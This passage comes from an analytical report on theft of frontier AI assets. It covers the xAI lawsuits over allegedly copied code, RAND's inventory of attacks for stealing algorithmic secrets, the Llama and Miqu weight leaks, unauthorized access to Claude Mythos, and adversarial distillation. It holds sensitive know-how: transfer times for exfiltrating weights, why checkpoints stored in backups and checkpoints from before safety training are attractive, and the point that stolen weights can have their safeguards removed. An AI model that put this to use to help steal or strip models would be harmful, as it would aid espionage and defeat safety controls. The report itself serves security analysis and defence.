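Li earned a doctorate in computer science from Stanford in 2024 and joined xAI that February as one of its first 20 or so engineers. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he helped develop and train Grok and had access to components across the company's entire technology stack. In the summer of 2025, xAI helped him sell about $7 million of his shares. He received the last payment on July 25, and xAI alleged that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage the same day. He resigned three days later and was due to start at OpenAI on August 19.

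xAI discovered the copying on August 11, during a routine review of logs from software that watches for files leaving the company. This took 17 days, compared with 19 months at Google, even though Li had allegedly renamed and compressed the files and deleted his system logs. But he had already left by then, after signing a statement that he had returned everything. xAI alleged that he admitted the theft in a handwritten note on August 14 or 15, with his lawyer present. It also alleged that he changed the password to the account holding the files on the day xAI first wrote to him, and that his lawyer later said he could not remember the new one.

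xAI was vague about what the files contained. It described "cutting-edge AI technologies" with better features than ChatGPT's, and said they could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of engineering. A plaintiff has every reason to make such an estimate large. By the first hearing, the accusation was that Li had taken xAI's "entire code base," as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

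In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), Judge Rita Lin found enough evidence to restrain Li while the case went on. That finding is preliminary, and Li's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the judge would issue some kind of order. Lin required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for examination. She also barred him from working on generative AI at any competitor of xAI, and from discussing the subject with a competitor's staff, until xAI confirmed that its files had been deleted. Deleting the files would not remove what Li remembers about how the code works. His confidentiality agreement would still cover that knowledge, but xAI would find a breach much harder to detect.

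OpenAI withdrew its job offer to Li, and FBI agents searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued him, according to law firm commentary collected in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. Li then invoked his right against self-incrimination, and Judge Lin ruled that he could invoke it question by question. In autumn 2025, prosecutors were investigating Li but had not charged him, and a hearing on a longer-lasting injunction was set for December 2.

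### The case against OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI on September 24, 2025. It alleged that OpenAI had hired at least eight of its employees to gain access to confidential information and had encouraged some of them to steal, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025). Besides Li, xAI named another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, who had allegedly sent source code from his work laptop to a personal device. It also accused a finance executive who had moved to a data center role at OpenAI.

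In an amended complaint in October, xAI listed what it considered secret. According to Beck Reed Riden's summary, the list included Grok's source code and architecture, training and fine-tuning processes, and methods of splitting text into tokens. It also included business plans and infrastructure designs similar in kind to the ones Ding took. xAI had said in its suit against Li that it also protects model weights as trade secrets, but they do not appear in this summary.

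Li's case is only weak evidence that rivals prefer methods to weights. Like Ding, he may never have had permission to copy the weights, and a weights file is much harder to upload unnoticed than compressed code. But such a preference would make sense, because a company with its own leading model has little use for a competitor's finished one.

OpenAI argued in its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) that xAI had described other people's conduct and never alleged that any code reached OpenAI. Li had never worked there. xAI had pointed to a cloud storage link that a recruiter sent Li the day before he allegedly copied the code. OpenAI said the link led to hiring paperwork, and noted that xAI itself alleged Li had put the code in his personal account. It denied that Li had given an interview presentation containing xAI's information. xAI itself believed that Fraiture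 had deleted the code before he started at OpenAI on September 2.

Lin dismissed the suit on February 24, 2026, because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI acquired the secrets, used them or told anyone to steal them, according to Beck Reed Riden. She gave xAI three weeks to amend its complaint. She also rejected the unfair competition claims because they depended on the same allegations, according to Schrager's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*. When xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate, Lin refused on the ground that a company should investigate before it sues, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

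xAI's success against Li had made the case against OpenAI harder to win. The restraining order kept him out of OpenAI, so xAI could not argue that he had used its code there.

xAI next alleged that OpenAI had encouraged a new employee to talk about work at his previous company. Lin dismissed the suit again on June 15, this time without permission to amend it. She held that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). She also found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Elon Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*.

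xAI filed a notice of appeal in July 2026, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs, which would require her to find that xAI had sued in bad faith. Both matters were pending in mid-July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. As the rulings stand, xAI has failed to state a case against OpenAI, and the question of whether Li stole trade secrets belongs to the separate suit against him.

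Apple sued OpenAI over hardware designs that same month and made the kind of allegations that Lin found missing from xAI's complaint. Apple claims that OpenAI's hardware chief told Apple employees to bring designs and prototypes to their job interviews.

### Proving that a company used a stolen method

Even if xAI had shown that its code reached OpenAI, it would still have needed evidence that OpenAI used it. Beck Reed Riden compares the problem with earlier software cases. In one, a product contained the same odd bugs as the plaintiff's code, which could hardly have happened without copying. In another, the self-driving car company WeRide sued a startup founded by its former chief executive. The startup demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after another WeRide manager left, and an expert testified that nobody could have built the system independently in that time. The startup had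 also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide, where WeRide's code would work. A judge found this evidence sufficient for a preliminary injunction.

Language models offer fewer clues, because a training method affects billions of weights at once and even the developers often can't explain which decision produced which ability. Competitors also release better models so often that a sudden improvement is weak evidence of theft. The argument WeRide's expert made will probably get weaker as AI agents take over more research, because a company will be able to say that its agents found the method in a few weeks. The company's internal experiment records could still settle the question, but a plaintiff normally sees those only after a judge lets the case go forward.

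### Why a decisive method can fit into one conversation

Lin's June ruling concerned a new employee talking about an old job, and some methods can be stolen through conversation alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe algorithmic secrets by six properties. Size, access, medium and observability affect how easily a secret gets out, while transferability and shelf life affect how much a thief will want it. The table applies these properties to two invented examples.

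| Property | Question | A complete code base | A finding that fits in a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | How much must the thief take? | Up to millions of lines | A few words and perhaps a number |
| Access | Who needs it for their work? | Many engineers, each for some parts | Anyone who plans a training run |
| Medium | Where is it kept? | Servers and laptops | Chats, slides and people's memories |
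| Observability | Can outsiders work it out from the product? | Hardly at all | Sometimes |
| Transferability | Does it work on other models and machines? | Only in part, since much of it fits one company's systems | Often |
| Shelf life | How long does it give an advantage? | Varies by part | Until someone publishes or rediscovers it |

How long a method takes to describe has little to do with how much work it took to develop. The K2 Team's 54 small training runs produced a single number, which an engineer could pass on in conversation. The listener would then have the result without running the experiments. A short hint that reveals only which approach worked can be almost as valuable, because the listener can skip the ones that failed.

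Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to protect. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It lets a model weigh every earlier word in a text when it predicts the next one. Participants in their study said that such an idea could leak in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The listener has to be an expert, because an outsider would probably not know which sentence mattered.

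A hacker can steal algorithmic secrets without taking any code, as an intrusion at OpenAI in early 2023 shows. The New York Times reported in July 2024, in "A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too," that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging system. The hacker took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 but chose not to announce the breach publicly. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and did not inform the FBI. A company that concentrates its defenses on the servers holding its weights could suffer the same kind of loss. There is no public evidence that anyone used the details, so the incident does not establish their value.

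### What worried RAND's experts

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based much of their study on a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty specialists in AI research, safety, hardware and security attended, half of them remotely. The researchers identified 44 ways to steal algorithmic secrets and matched each to the classes of attacker that could carry it out. The specialists gave yes-or-no judgments on whether each attack was feasible and whether a defender could reduce the risk, and the researchers combined these into scores from one to five. They compared the scores for attackers and defenses to find where protection was too weak, and used the gaps to set their five insight security levels.

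Most of the 44 attacks also appear in RAND's earlier work on model weights. Six are specific to methods, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, exploiting former employees and drawing information out of people in conversation. A glimpse of a settings page could reveal a method, but reading a screen is of little use for stealing a file of several hundred gigabytes.

The participants worried most about human sources. This category includes bribery, extortion, seduction and getting an agent hired, but the researchers also emphasized ordinary employees who say too much at conferences and parties. They judged several attacks feasible even for amateurs, including the use of exposed passwords and badly configured systems, which rely mainly on the defender's mistakes. They also worried that a company's AI coding assistant, with access to most of its code, might show an employee material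 from a project the employee was not allowed to see.

The study reports twenty people's judgments of feasibility and does not count actual thefts by each route, so it is better evidence of what is possible than of what happens. Their concern about people does fit the known cases. Liew relied on retired engineers, Sinovel hired one and Ding was an employee, while xAI has accused people who were leaving for a competitor. The OpenAI intrusion is an exception because the thief broke in from outside, though the material was still a record of employees talking. Thefts of methods that people carry away in memory are rarely discovered.

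The courts offer little protection against this route. Beck Reed Riden explains that California rejects the argument that a new employee will inevitably use an old employer's secrets, and merely having a secret is not misappropriation there. Lin's second ruling also allows a company to ask new employees what they worked on. An employee who reveals too much in answering could still be breaking an agreement, but the former employer will rarely find out.

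### How much compute a stolen lead is worth

One way to price a method is by the computing power, or compute, that it saves. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of *g* every year, and that a thief is *m* months behind the leader. If the thief steals everything the leader knows, its chips can do the work of

**g^(m/12)**

times as many. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put *g* at about three, which is the halving of compute every eight months expressed as a yearly rate. A six-month lead is then worth the square root of three, or about 1.7 times the thief's compute, so a developer with 10,000 chips could train as if it had 17,000. In "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated a faster rate of about sixfold a year. At that rate the same lead is worth about 2.4 times the thief's compute, or 24,000 chips.

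| Lead stolen | Methods improve threefold a year | Methods improve sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 3 times | 6 times |

As in the earlier formula, a shorter lead can cancel out the effect of faster progress. If methods improved sixfold a year instead of threefold, but the typical lead shrank from six months to three, stealing that lead would be equivalent to multiplying the thief's compute by 1.6 instead of 1.7.

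These multipliers apply only on the day of the theft. If the thief would have learned the same methods within six months anyway, the advantage shrinks to nothing over that period. At the threefold rate, the multiplier averages about 1.3 over the six months. A rival that spends $1 billion a year on training compute would gain the equivalent of about $170 million from a single theft at the threefold rate, or $310 million at the sixfold rate. A rival that spends $10 million a year would gain $1.7 million or $3.1 million, which may not cover the cost and risk of the attempt.

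Lasting access is worth more than a single theft because a thief with a source inside the company, or hidden access to its messaging system, would not fall behind again. At the threefold rate, the billion-dollar rival would gain about $370 million every six months for as long as the access lasted. A state therefore has good reason to prefer recruiting an employee to copying a single file.

The two rates also lead to different conclusions about whether methods or computing power has contributed more to AI's progress. The compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Methods have therefore contributed less than added compute at the threefold rate, and slightly more at the sixfold rate.

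### Reasons a stolen method may be worth less

Some methods save much less compute on small models than on large ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that methods had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The important innovations they tested in small models accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding innovations that others had measured brought the total to less than a hundredfold. Most of the gain they could explain came from replacing an older design with the transformer, whose advantage grows as models get larger.

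A six-month lead may therefore give a thief with a small cluster much less than the equivalent of 1.7 times its compute. A large competitor or a well-equipped state could get the full benefit. For the same reason, small experiments are a poor way to judge a stolen method, so a thief may have to risk an expensive training run to learn whether it works.

Algorithmic secrets multiply what a developer can do with its chips and engineers, so they do little for a thief who has few of either. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the Chinese developer DeepSeek to show how far methods can make up for a shortage of chips. Its models rivaled leading American ones on several tests, with about a tenth of the compute and budget. DeepSeek put the computing cost of one model's final training run at $5.6 million, but that excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts estimated that the company had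 spent well over $500 million on hardware. DeepSeek already had a large cluster, and the engineers to use it, when better methods helped it.

A stolen method is also useful only where the victim is ahead. xAI called Grok 4 one of the most advanced models in the world, possibly the best, but a company can lead overall without being ahead of OpenAI at a particular stage of training, in which case the lead is zero months and the multiplier is one. Li's alleged files would probably have been worth more to a developer a year behind xAI than to one of its closest competitors. A code base would have little value for OpenAI if it mostly solved problems OpenAI had already solved another way.

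The yearly rates also include progress that everyone can use. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and the K2 Team has released its methods along with its models. A thief gains only from the methods a developer has kept secret, so stealing "six months" of methods may bring much less progress than the table indicates. Hiring also spreads much of what developers keep secret. If xAI is right that eight of its people moved to OpenAI in a few months, they took years of experience with them, whether or not anyone copied files.

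But some competitors can hire more easily than others. An American rival can offer an engineer a better salary and, in California, ask about past work with little legal risk, so it has less reason to steal. A foreign government that can't recruit the same people openly has to find an insider or break in. The methods that spread most easily between neighboring companies may therefore be the ones a distant competitor has most reason to steal.

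## Model weights and checkpoints, from the Llama leak to closed frontier models

Engineers can take methods to a new employer in their heads, but they can't memorize billions of weights, so someone has to copy the file. The weights of two leading language models have leaked publicly, Meta's Llama in 2023 and a Mistral model known as Miqu in 2024. Both developers had already given copies to outsiders, so neither leak required a break-in.

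### Meta's Llama weights

Meta announced Llama on February 24, 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights. It published the code but gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. About a week later, an anonymous user called "llamanon" posted the smallest and largest models on the message board 4chan, as Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) reports. The user shared them as torrents, which let people download from one another instead of a central site, so Meta could not stop the copying by getting one page removed. It is unclear whether llamanon was an approved researcher or got the files from one.

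A Meta spokesperson said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the policy. Vaughan-Nichols (2023) reports in *Meta releases big new open source AI large language model* that the company sent takedown requests to GitHub and Hugging Face but gave up once copies had spread across the web. In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them. They also asked whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own machines, which would have kept the weights in-house.

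Llama could continue a piece of text but had not learned to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Outsiders added those abilities within days. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published a leaked memo, *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, in which a Google researcher listed what they built. On March 12, nine days after the leak by the memo's dating, a developer got the model running, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer. The next day Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a version that followed instructions, and another developer's code did the same training in hours on a single gaming graphics card. By March 18 Llama ran at a practical speed on a MacBook. Vicuna, a chatbot from several universities, cost $300 to train.

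These projects were cheap because Meta had already paid for pretraining, the expensive part. Hobbyists and academics gained the most. Meta's license barred commercial use, and the Google researcher pointed out that individuals could ignore it more easily than companies could. Meta itself may have gained more than it lost. The researcher's memo called it the "one clear winner" because outsiders were doing free work to improve models built on its design, although this was one employee's opinion and the publishers disagreed with the memo.

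On March 28 the chip company Cerebras released models trained from scratch, and the Google researcher concluded that outsiders no longer depended on Llama. This was premature, because the memo compared the Cerebras models with other imitations of OpenAI's GPT-3, not with Llama. The leak clearly lost its value on July 18, when Meta (2023) released the weights of Llama 2, a better model, free for research and commercial use, so T in the formula was about four and a half months.

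### Mistral's Miqu

Around January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. In early tests it matched or beat Mixtral, the French developer Mistral's best openly released model, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. On one test, only GPT-4 scored higher.

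VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked one of the company's models. The file was a quantized copy of an old model, and Mistral had watermarked it, presumably to trace leaks. Other people soon posted an unquantized version, although expanding a quantized file can't restore its lost precision. Mensch suggested in a comment that the poster "might consider attribution", but he didn't ask Hugging Face to remove the model.

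He had little reason to do more. Mistral had made the model by training Llama 2 further, so much of what leaked was already public. The model was also four months old when it leaked, since its pretraining had finished the day Mistral released its first model, which the company dates to September 27, 2023. Mistral launched a stronger commercial model, Mistral Large, 29 days after the leak. In April 2024, less than three months after the leak, Meta released the weights of Llama 3, which included a better free model of the same size as Miqu.

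Both leaked models lost their value quickly because a developer gave away something at least as good. A stolen closed model would stay valuable for as long as it outperformed the best open models, so the weights of a closed frontier model would probably be worth more than these cases suggest.

### Whether anyone has stolen a closed frontier model

As of December 5, 2026, there appears to be no public court finding, company admission or government accusation that anyone has stolen the weights of a closed frontier model, and the nearest reports describe other activity. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through their outputs, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), but this kind of copying doesn't require the weights. The same month, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using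 a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, had broken into OpenAI. They were taking part in a bug-hunting program, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026), so the intrusion was a security test rather than a theft.

The lack of a public case is fairly good evidence that thieves who want attention or customers have not stolen a leading model. People noticed Llama and Miqu within hours or days because the leakers posted them, and a criminal group selling a leading model would have trouble hiding it. The lack of a case is much weaker evidence about states. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most such intruders also go undetected for years. An intelligence service that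 had copied a model in 2025 could still be using it in secret.

The companies' defenses do not rule out theft by a state. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, which is not meant to stop states. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the report and Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI companies have also been recruiting from US intelligence agencies. The hiring suggests that they take the threat seriously, but it doesn't suggest that a theft has occurred.

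### Unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 40 companies because of its skill at finding security flaws. A handful of people in a private Discord chat reportedly gained access the day the model was announced. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) summarizes Bloomberg's account in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that access, along with information hackers had taken from the training data supplier Mercor, to guess where the model was located. They kept using the model and showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

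The group could send requests to the model and read its answers, but there is no sign that it had the weights, despite the word "leaked" in the headline. The weights stayed on machines the group didn't control. The Next Web reports that Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond one vendor's environment. Anthropic later revoked the access, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity center, Cal-CSIC.

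Anthropic could do that only because it still held the file. A company that runs the model can cut off users, limit their usage, read their requests and change the model's safeguards. Meta had no such control over people who had downloaded Llama. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a Discord group could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence, and even if he was right, a Chinese agency with a working login could have used the model but would not have had its weights.

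### How long a copy takes

Stealing a model's weights means copying a very large file. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, occupies 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 4.4 hours over a connection that carries a billion bits a second, and about 18.5 days at 10 million bits a second. The table compares this with other artifacts.

| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
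|---|---|---|---|
| One page of method notes | 3 kilobytes | Far under a thousandth of a second | About two thousandths of a second |
| Ding's 14,000 pages, as plain text | 42 megabytes | A third of a second | 34 seconds |
| A small distilled model | 18 gigabytes | 2.4 minutes | 4 hours |
| Two trillion weights at half a byte each | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| Two trillion weights at one byte each | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
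| A checkpoint for resuming training | 24 terabytes | 2.2 days | 222 days |

The last row assumes 12 bytes per weight because a common training setup stores a high-precision copy of each weight and two running averages, each taking four bytes. A thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need the averages.

These times explain why RAND suggests hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. Such a limit need not slow service for customers, because text answers contain little data. A 10-megabit connection can carry more than a million characters of text a second, far more than one server writes. But the limit has to cover the whole site, because a thief who could send pieces of the file through 100 such connections would again need only 4.4 hours. Network limits also don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, and ordinary drives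 hold 2 terabytes.

No comparable limit would protect methods, because a company's engineers couldn't work over connections so slow that a page of notes took a day to transfer.

### The five settings where copies exist

A limit like this works only if the company knows where all its copies are. RAND considered five settings in which a developer has to protect a model. The reasons for exposure in the table are inferences from how each setting works, not RAND's own ranking.

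| Setting | What happens there | Why copies are exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Large clusters produce the model | Regular saving creates many checkpoints, some in backup storage |
| Research | Staff study and further train finished models | Many people run new and varied code on the weights |
| Internal use | Employees and their AI agents work with the model | The newest models are here before release |
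| Public API | Customers send requests over the internet | The weights sit in many data centers, on machines that must answer outsiders |
| On-premises | Another organization runs the model itself | The developer depends on that organization's staff and security |

Llama and Miqu both leaked after their developers gave outsiders copies of the weights. Meta sent Llama's weights to outside researchers, and Mistral gave a customer a file that one of the customer's employees could upload. In the Mythos incident, outsiders could use the model but, as far as is known, could not copy it. These cases suggest that a developer's first precaution should be to let outsiders use a model without giving them its weights. Two leaks are a small sample, though, and neither developer guarded its model as closely as a closed frontier company would. The leaks show how weights can escape when a developer shares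 them, but provide little evidence about break-ins at a training cluster.

Research may be the hardest setting to lock down inside a company. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, Thiergart (2025) said some researchers still kept weights on their laptops, though she expected companies to phase this out. RAND argued that staff could work through software that runs or adjusts the model but makes the weights difficult to copy, since few researchers need to read the weights directly. This software would restrict researchers who want to inspect or rewrite the model's internal parts, so a company would need some exceptions, and each exception is another way to reach the weights.

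If a company protects its released model but stores old training checkpoints in an ordinary backup, attackers can target the backup instead. RAND lists less secure copies of sensitive data among the routes attackers could use.

### What different checkpoints offer

A base model is the checkpoint at the end of pretraining. It has most of the general knowledge the finished model will have, but it continues text rather than carrying out requests. Llama was a base model, and its history shows how unpolished such models are and how quickly others can improve them. A base model is most useful to a buyer that can do the later training itself and turn the model into a product of its own design. It has also learned fewer of the habits and stock phrases that might later reveal its origin.

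A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining is less capable than the finished model and usually not worth running, but a thief can continue training it, particularly if the stolen copy includes the optimizer state. That requires a large cluster, suitable data and some knowledge of the developer's settings, so it suits a rival developer or a state. A series of checkpoints could also reveal something about the developer's methods. A rival with NVIDIA's checkpoints from before and after the company added legal data could have measured how much the model's legal skill improved, but would have had to guess the cause.

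Checkpoints from before safety training appeal to people who want a model that doesn't refuse. The senators noted that Llama would write a note from a fake son asking for money, which ChatGPT declined to do. Thiergart pointed out that someone with stolen weights can remove the safety training, so an earlier checkpoint is probably useful to a skilled thief mainly because it saves some work. It matters more to someone who can run a model but doesn't know how to retrain one.

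An unreleased model is most valuable to a thief who can use it right away, while nobody else can buy it and defenders haven't prepared for it. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Anthropic used Mythos to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. A thief who had the weights a few months earlier could have searched for the same flaws before they were fixed. Each repair by companies with authorized access would have made the stolen copy less useful for attacking that software.

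### Base models as reinforcement learning does more

In 2023, outsiders needed ten days and a few hundred dollars to turn a leaked base model into a usable assistant. Finishing a stolen model now takes much more work. The checkpoint from the start of the RL run for Xiaomi's flagship model, which had probably already been trained on worked examples, scored about four-fifths as high on DeepSWE as the finished model. To make up the difference, a thief with that checkpoint would have needed thousands of checked tasks, working graders and the chips to run them.

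Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer spends $100 million on pretraining and $5 million on RL. The base model then accounts for about 95 percent of the training cost, and a thief could finish the training for about $5 million. If RL spending grows to $100 million, the base model accounts for only half of the cost. Stealing it still saves $100 million for a rival that would otherwise have pretrained a similar model, but the rival must spend another $100 million on RL, and build or obtain the environments, to match the original.

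The effect therefore depends on the thief. A stolen base model may keep or even gain value for a large developer with its own RL environments, since better RL gets more out of a strong base model. It loses nearly all its value for a criminal group, which can't do the RL training itself and is left with an unfinished model that lags further behind those it could buy legally.

Checkpoints from late in RL become more attractive to all potential thieves. They have nearly all of the finished model's ability, and some may predate the last round of safety training. A company that strictly protects the release but applies looser rules to "intermediate" copies would protect these checkpoints much too weakly. If pretraining began to improve faster than RL, base models would regain some of their appeal to thieves.

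### Why weights gain value as models work unaided

Thiergart argued that losing control of a model's weights matters more as models become able to replace human workers. A thief whose stolen model needs constant help is limited by the size of its own staff. If a group of ten people, the size of RAND's OC3 team, stole a model that attempts programming or hacking tasks, and each attempt took 15 minutes of a person's time to set up and check, the group could handle 320 attempts in an eight-hour day. With a better model that needed only one minute per attempt, it could handle 4,800.

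At that point the group runs out of chips before it runs out of people. Two trillion weights at one byte each fill 2,000 gigabytes of chip memory. Nvidia's H200, a common AI chip, has 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone need 15 H200s, or in practice two servers with eight chips each. Xiaomi's training attempts averaged around 130,000 tokens. If the 16 chips process 2,000 tokens a second in total, they could complete one attempt of that length every 65 seconds, or about 1,330 a day.

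With the first model, the group would manage 320 attempts a day and leave most of its computing power idle. With the second, the same chips would reach their limit of 1,330 attempts a day, about four times as many. Further gains in independence would make each attempt more valuable, because the model could take on harder tasks, but would not raise the number of attempts. A company that wanted a million attempts a day would need about 12,000 chips.

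### Chips as a limit on stolen weights

A thief's access to chips therefore largely determines U in the formula, the share of the value that the thief can use. The United States has tried to restrict that access for Chinese companies, which had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centers without importing them. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...", November 2026).

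The rule would limit what some thieves could do with a stolen model, though that isn't its aim. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times (November 2026), "US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development". To run a stolen model, a company that short of chips would have to take them from its own training or customers. It would gain only the difference between the stolen model and the one it already had, on however many chips it could spare.

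A chip shortage protects a developer's market much better than it limits espionage and sabotage. Sixteen chips provide little computing power, and an intelligence service can put its own work first on whatever chips its country has. A state that wanted a stolen model to search for flaws in a few hundred important programs might need only a small cluster.

A thief's supply of chips also affects which artifacts are worth taking. The same 16 chips that run the original model could run dozens of copies of an 18-gigabyte model, each much faster. A thief with few chips may therefore prefer a small distilled model, which the thief can make without stealing a file.

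## Capabilities copied through the outputs of Claude and GPT

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. This copies some of the teacher's abilities without access to its files. Leading developers routinely distill their own models, and *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, distinguishes authorized distillation from adversarial distillation. American developers accuse Chinese companies of distilling Claude and GPT without permission and on a huge scale.

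### How a company distills a model

The company first chooses its prompts. To improve a programming model, it needs many varied programming problems, preferably ones that its own model gets wrong. Real customers' requests are a good source. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Xiaomi saved conversations between its users and its own models and replayed them to Claude.

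The company then collects the responses. It may save only the final answers, or also the reasoning, which is the text a model writes while working toward an answer. Reasoning is usually more useful because the student model can learn from it how to reach an answer, so some developers show customers only a summary.

Engineers then filter the outputs, discarding wrong answers, duplicates and refusals. They can check code by running tests and mathematics by comparing results with known solutions. For open-ended work, they can ask a model to grade the responses. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese developer Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, had Claude do this grading and cleaning as well.

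Finally, the student learns to predict the teacher's response one token at a time. For a response of *N* tokens, training lowers

**loss = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)**

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's *i*-th token after reading the prompt and all the earlier tokens. A student that gives every token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. Pretraining uses the same calculation on ordinary text.

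*The Distillation Game* (2026) includes a small test of how much a model improves when trained on another model's reasoning. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with about 3 billion weights, on outputs from Gemini, Claude and GPT. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the model scored 0.76 percent before training and 3.43 percent after training on questions and answers alone. When the training data included reasoning from one of the three commercial models, it scored between 51.75 and 54.78 percent.

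The benefit of adding reasoning was much smaller on MATH, a set of competition problems. The student scored 11.25 percent after training on questions and answers alone, and between 12.09 and 16.33 percent when the training data included reasoning. Before training, it scored below 1 percent on easy problems, which suggests that it often failed to give its answer in the expected format. Part of its large gain on those problems may therefore come from learning the format. The test is good evidence that reasoning can teach a student more than answers alone, but it is a poor guide to how much a company with a much larger student would gain.

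### What a distilled model lacks

The student doesn't receive the teacher's weights or the methods that produced them. A distiller can see that Claude is good at a task but not which data or training run made it so. When the teacher's developer releases a better model, the distiller has to collect new responses. The student also copies any of the teacher's mistakes that the filter misses. A small student has limited capacity to store a large teacher's knowledge.

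According to Anthropic, safeguards don't carry over to a distilled model. Some are separate programs that screen requests, so they never appear in the responses used for training. The original model's refusals could carry over if they stayed in the training data, but a distiller has good reason to remove them. Anthropic also says that a distilled model in its experiments gained dangerous biological and hacking abilities even when the responses contained little about those subjects. It gave no figures, so the size of this effect is hard to judge.

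A distiller can, however, do more with a model than imitate it. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen models, also used Claude to develop its infrastructure, build training tasks and research model designs. This help could teach Alibaba something about building models, although Claude would not necessarily have access to Anthropic's own secrets.

### The developer's own small models

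The small models that developers distill from their own large ones are a separate target because a thief has to steal the file, as with any other weights. The developer can train a small model on the large model's full reasoning and on the probabilities it gave every possible next token, whereas an outsider sees only the chosen token. The developer's small model is therefore likely to be better than one of the same size that a rival trains on purchased answers.

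The small model is also much easier to move, since transferring it over a slow connection would take hours rather than the weeks needed for the large model. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) lists customers' own machines and portable devices among the places where small models are useful. Someone could copy the file from any of these installations.

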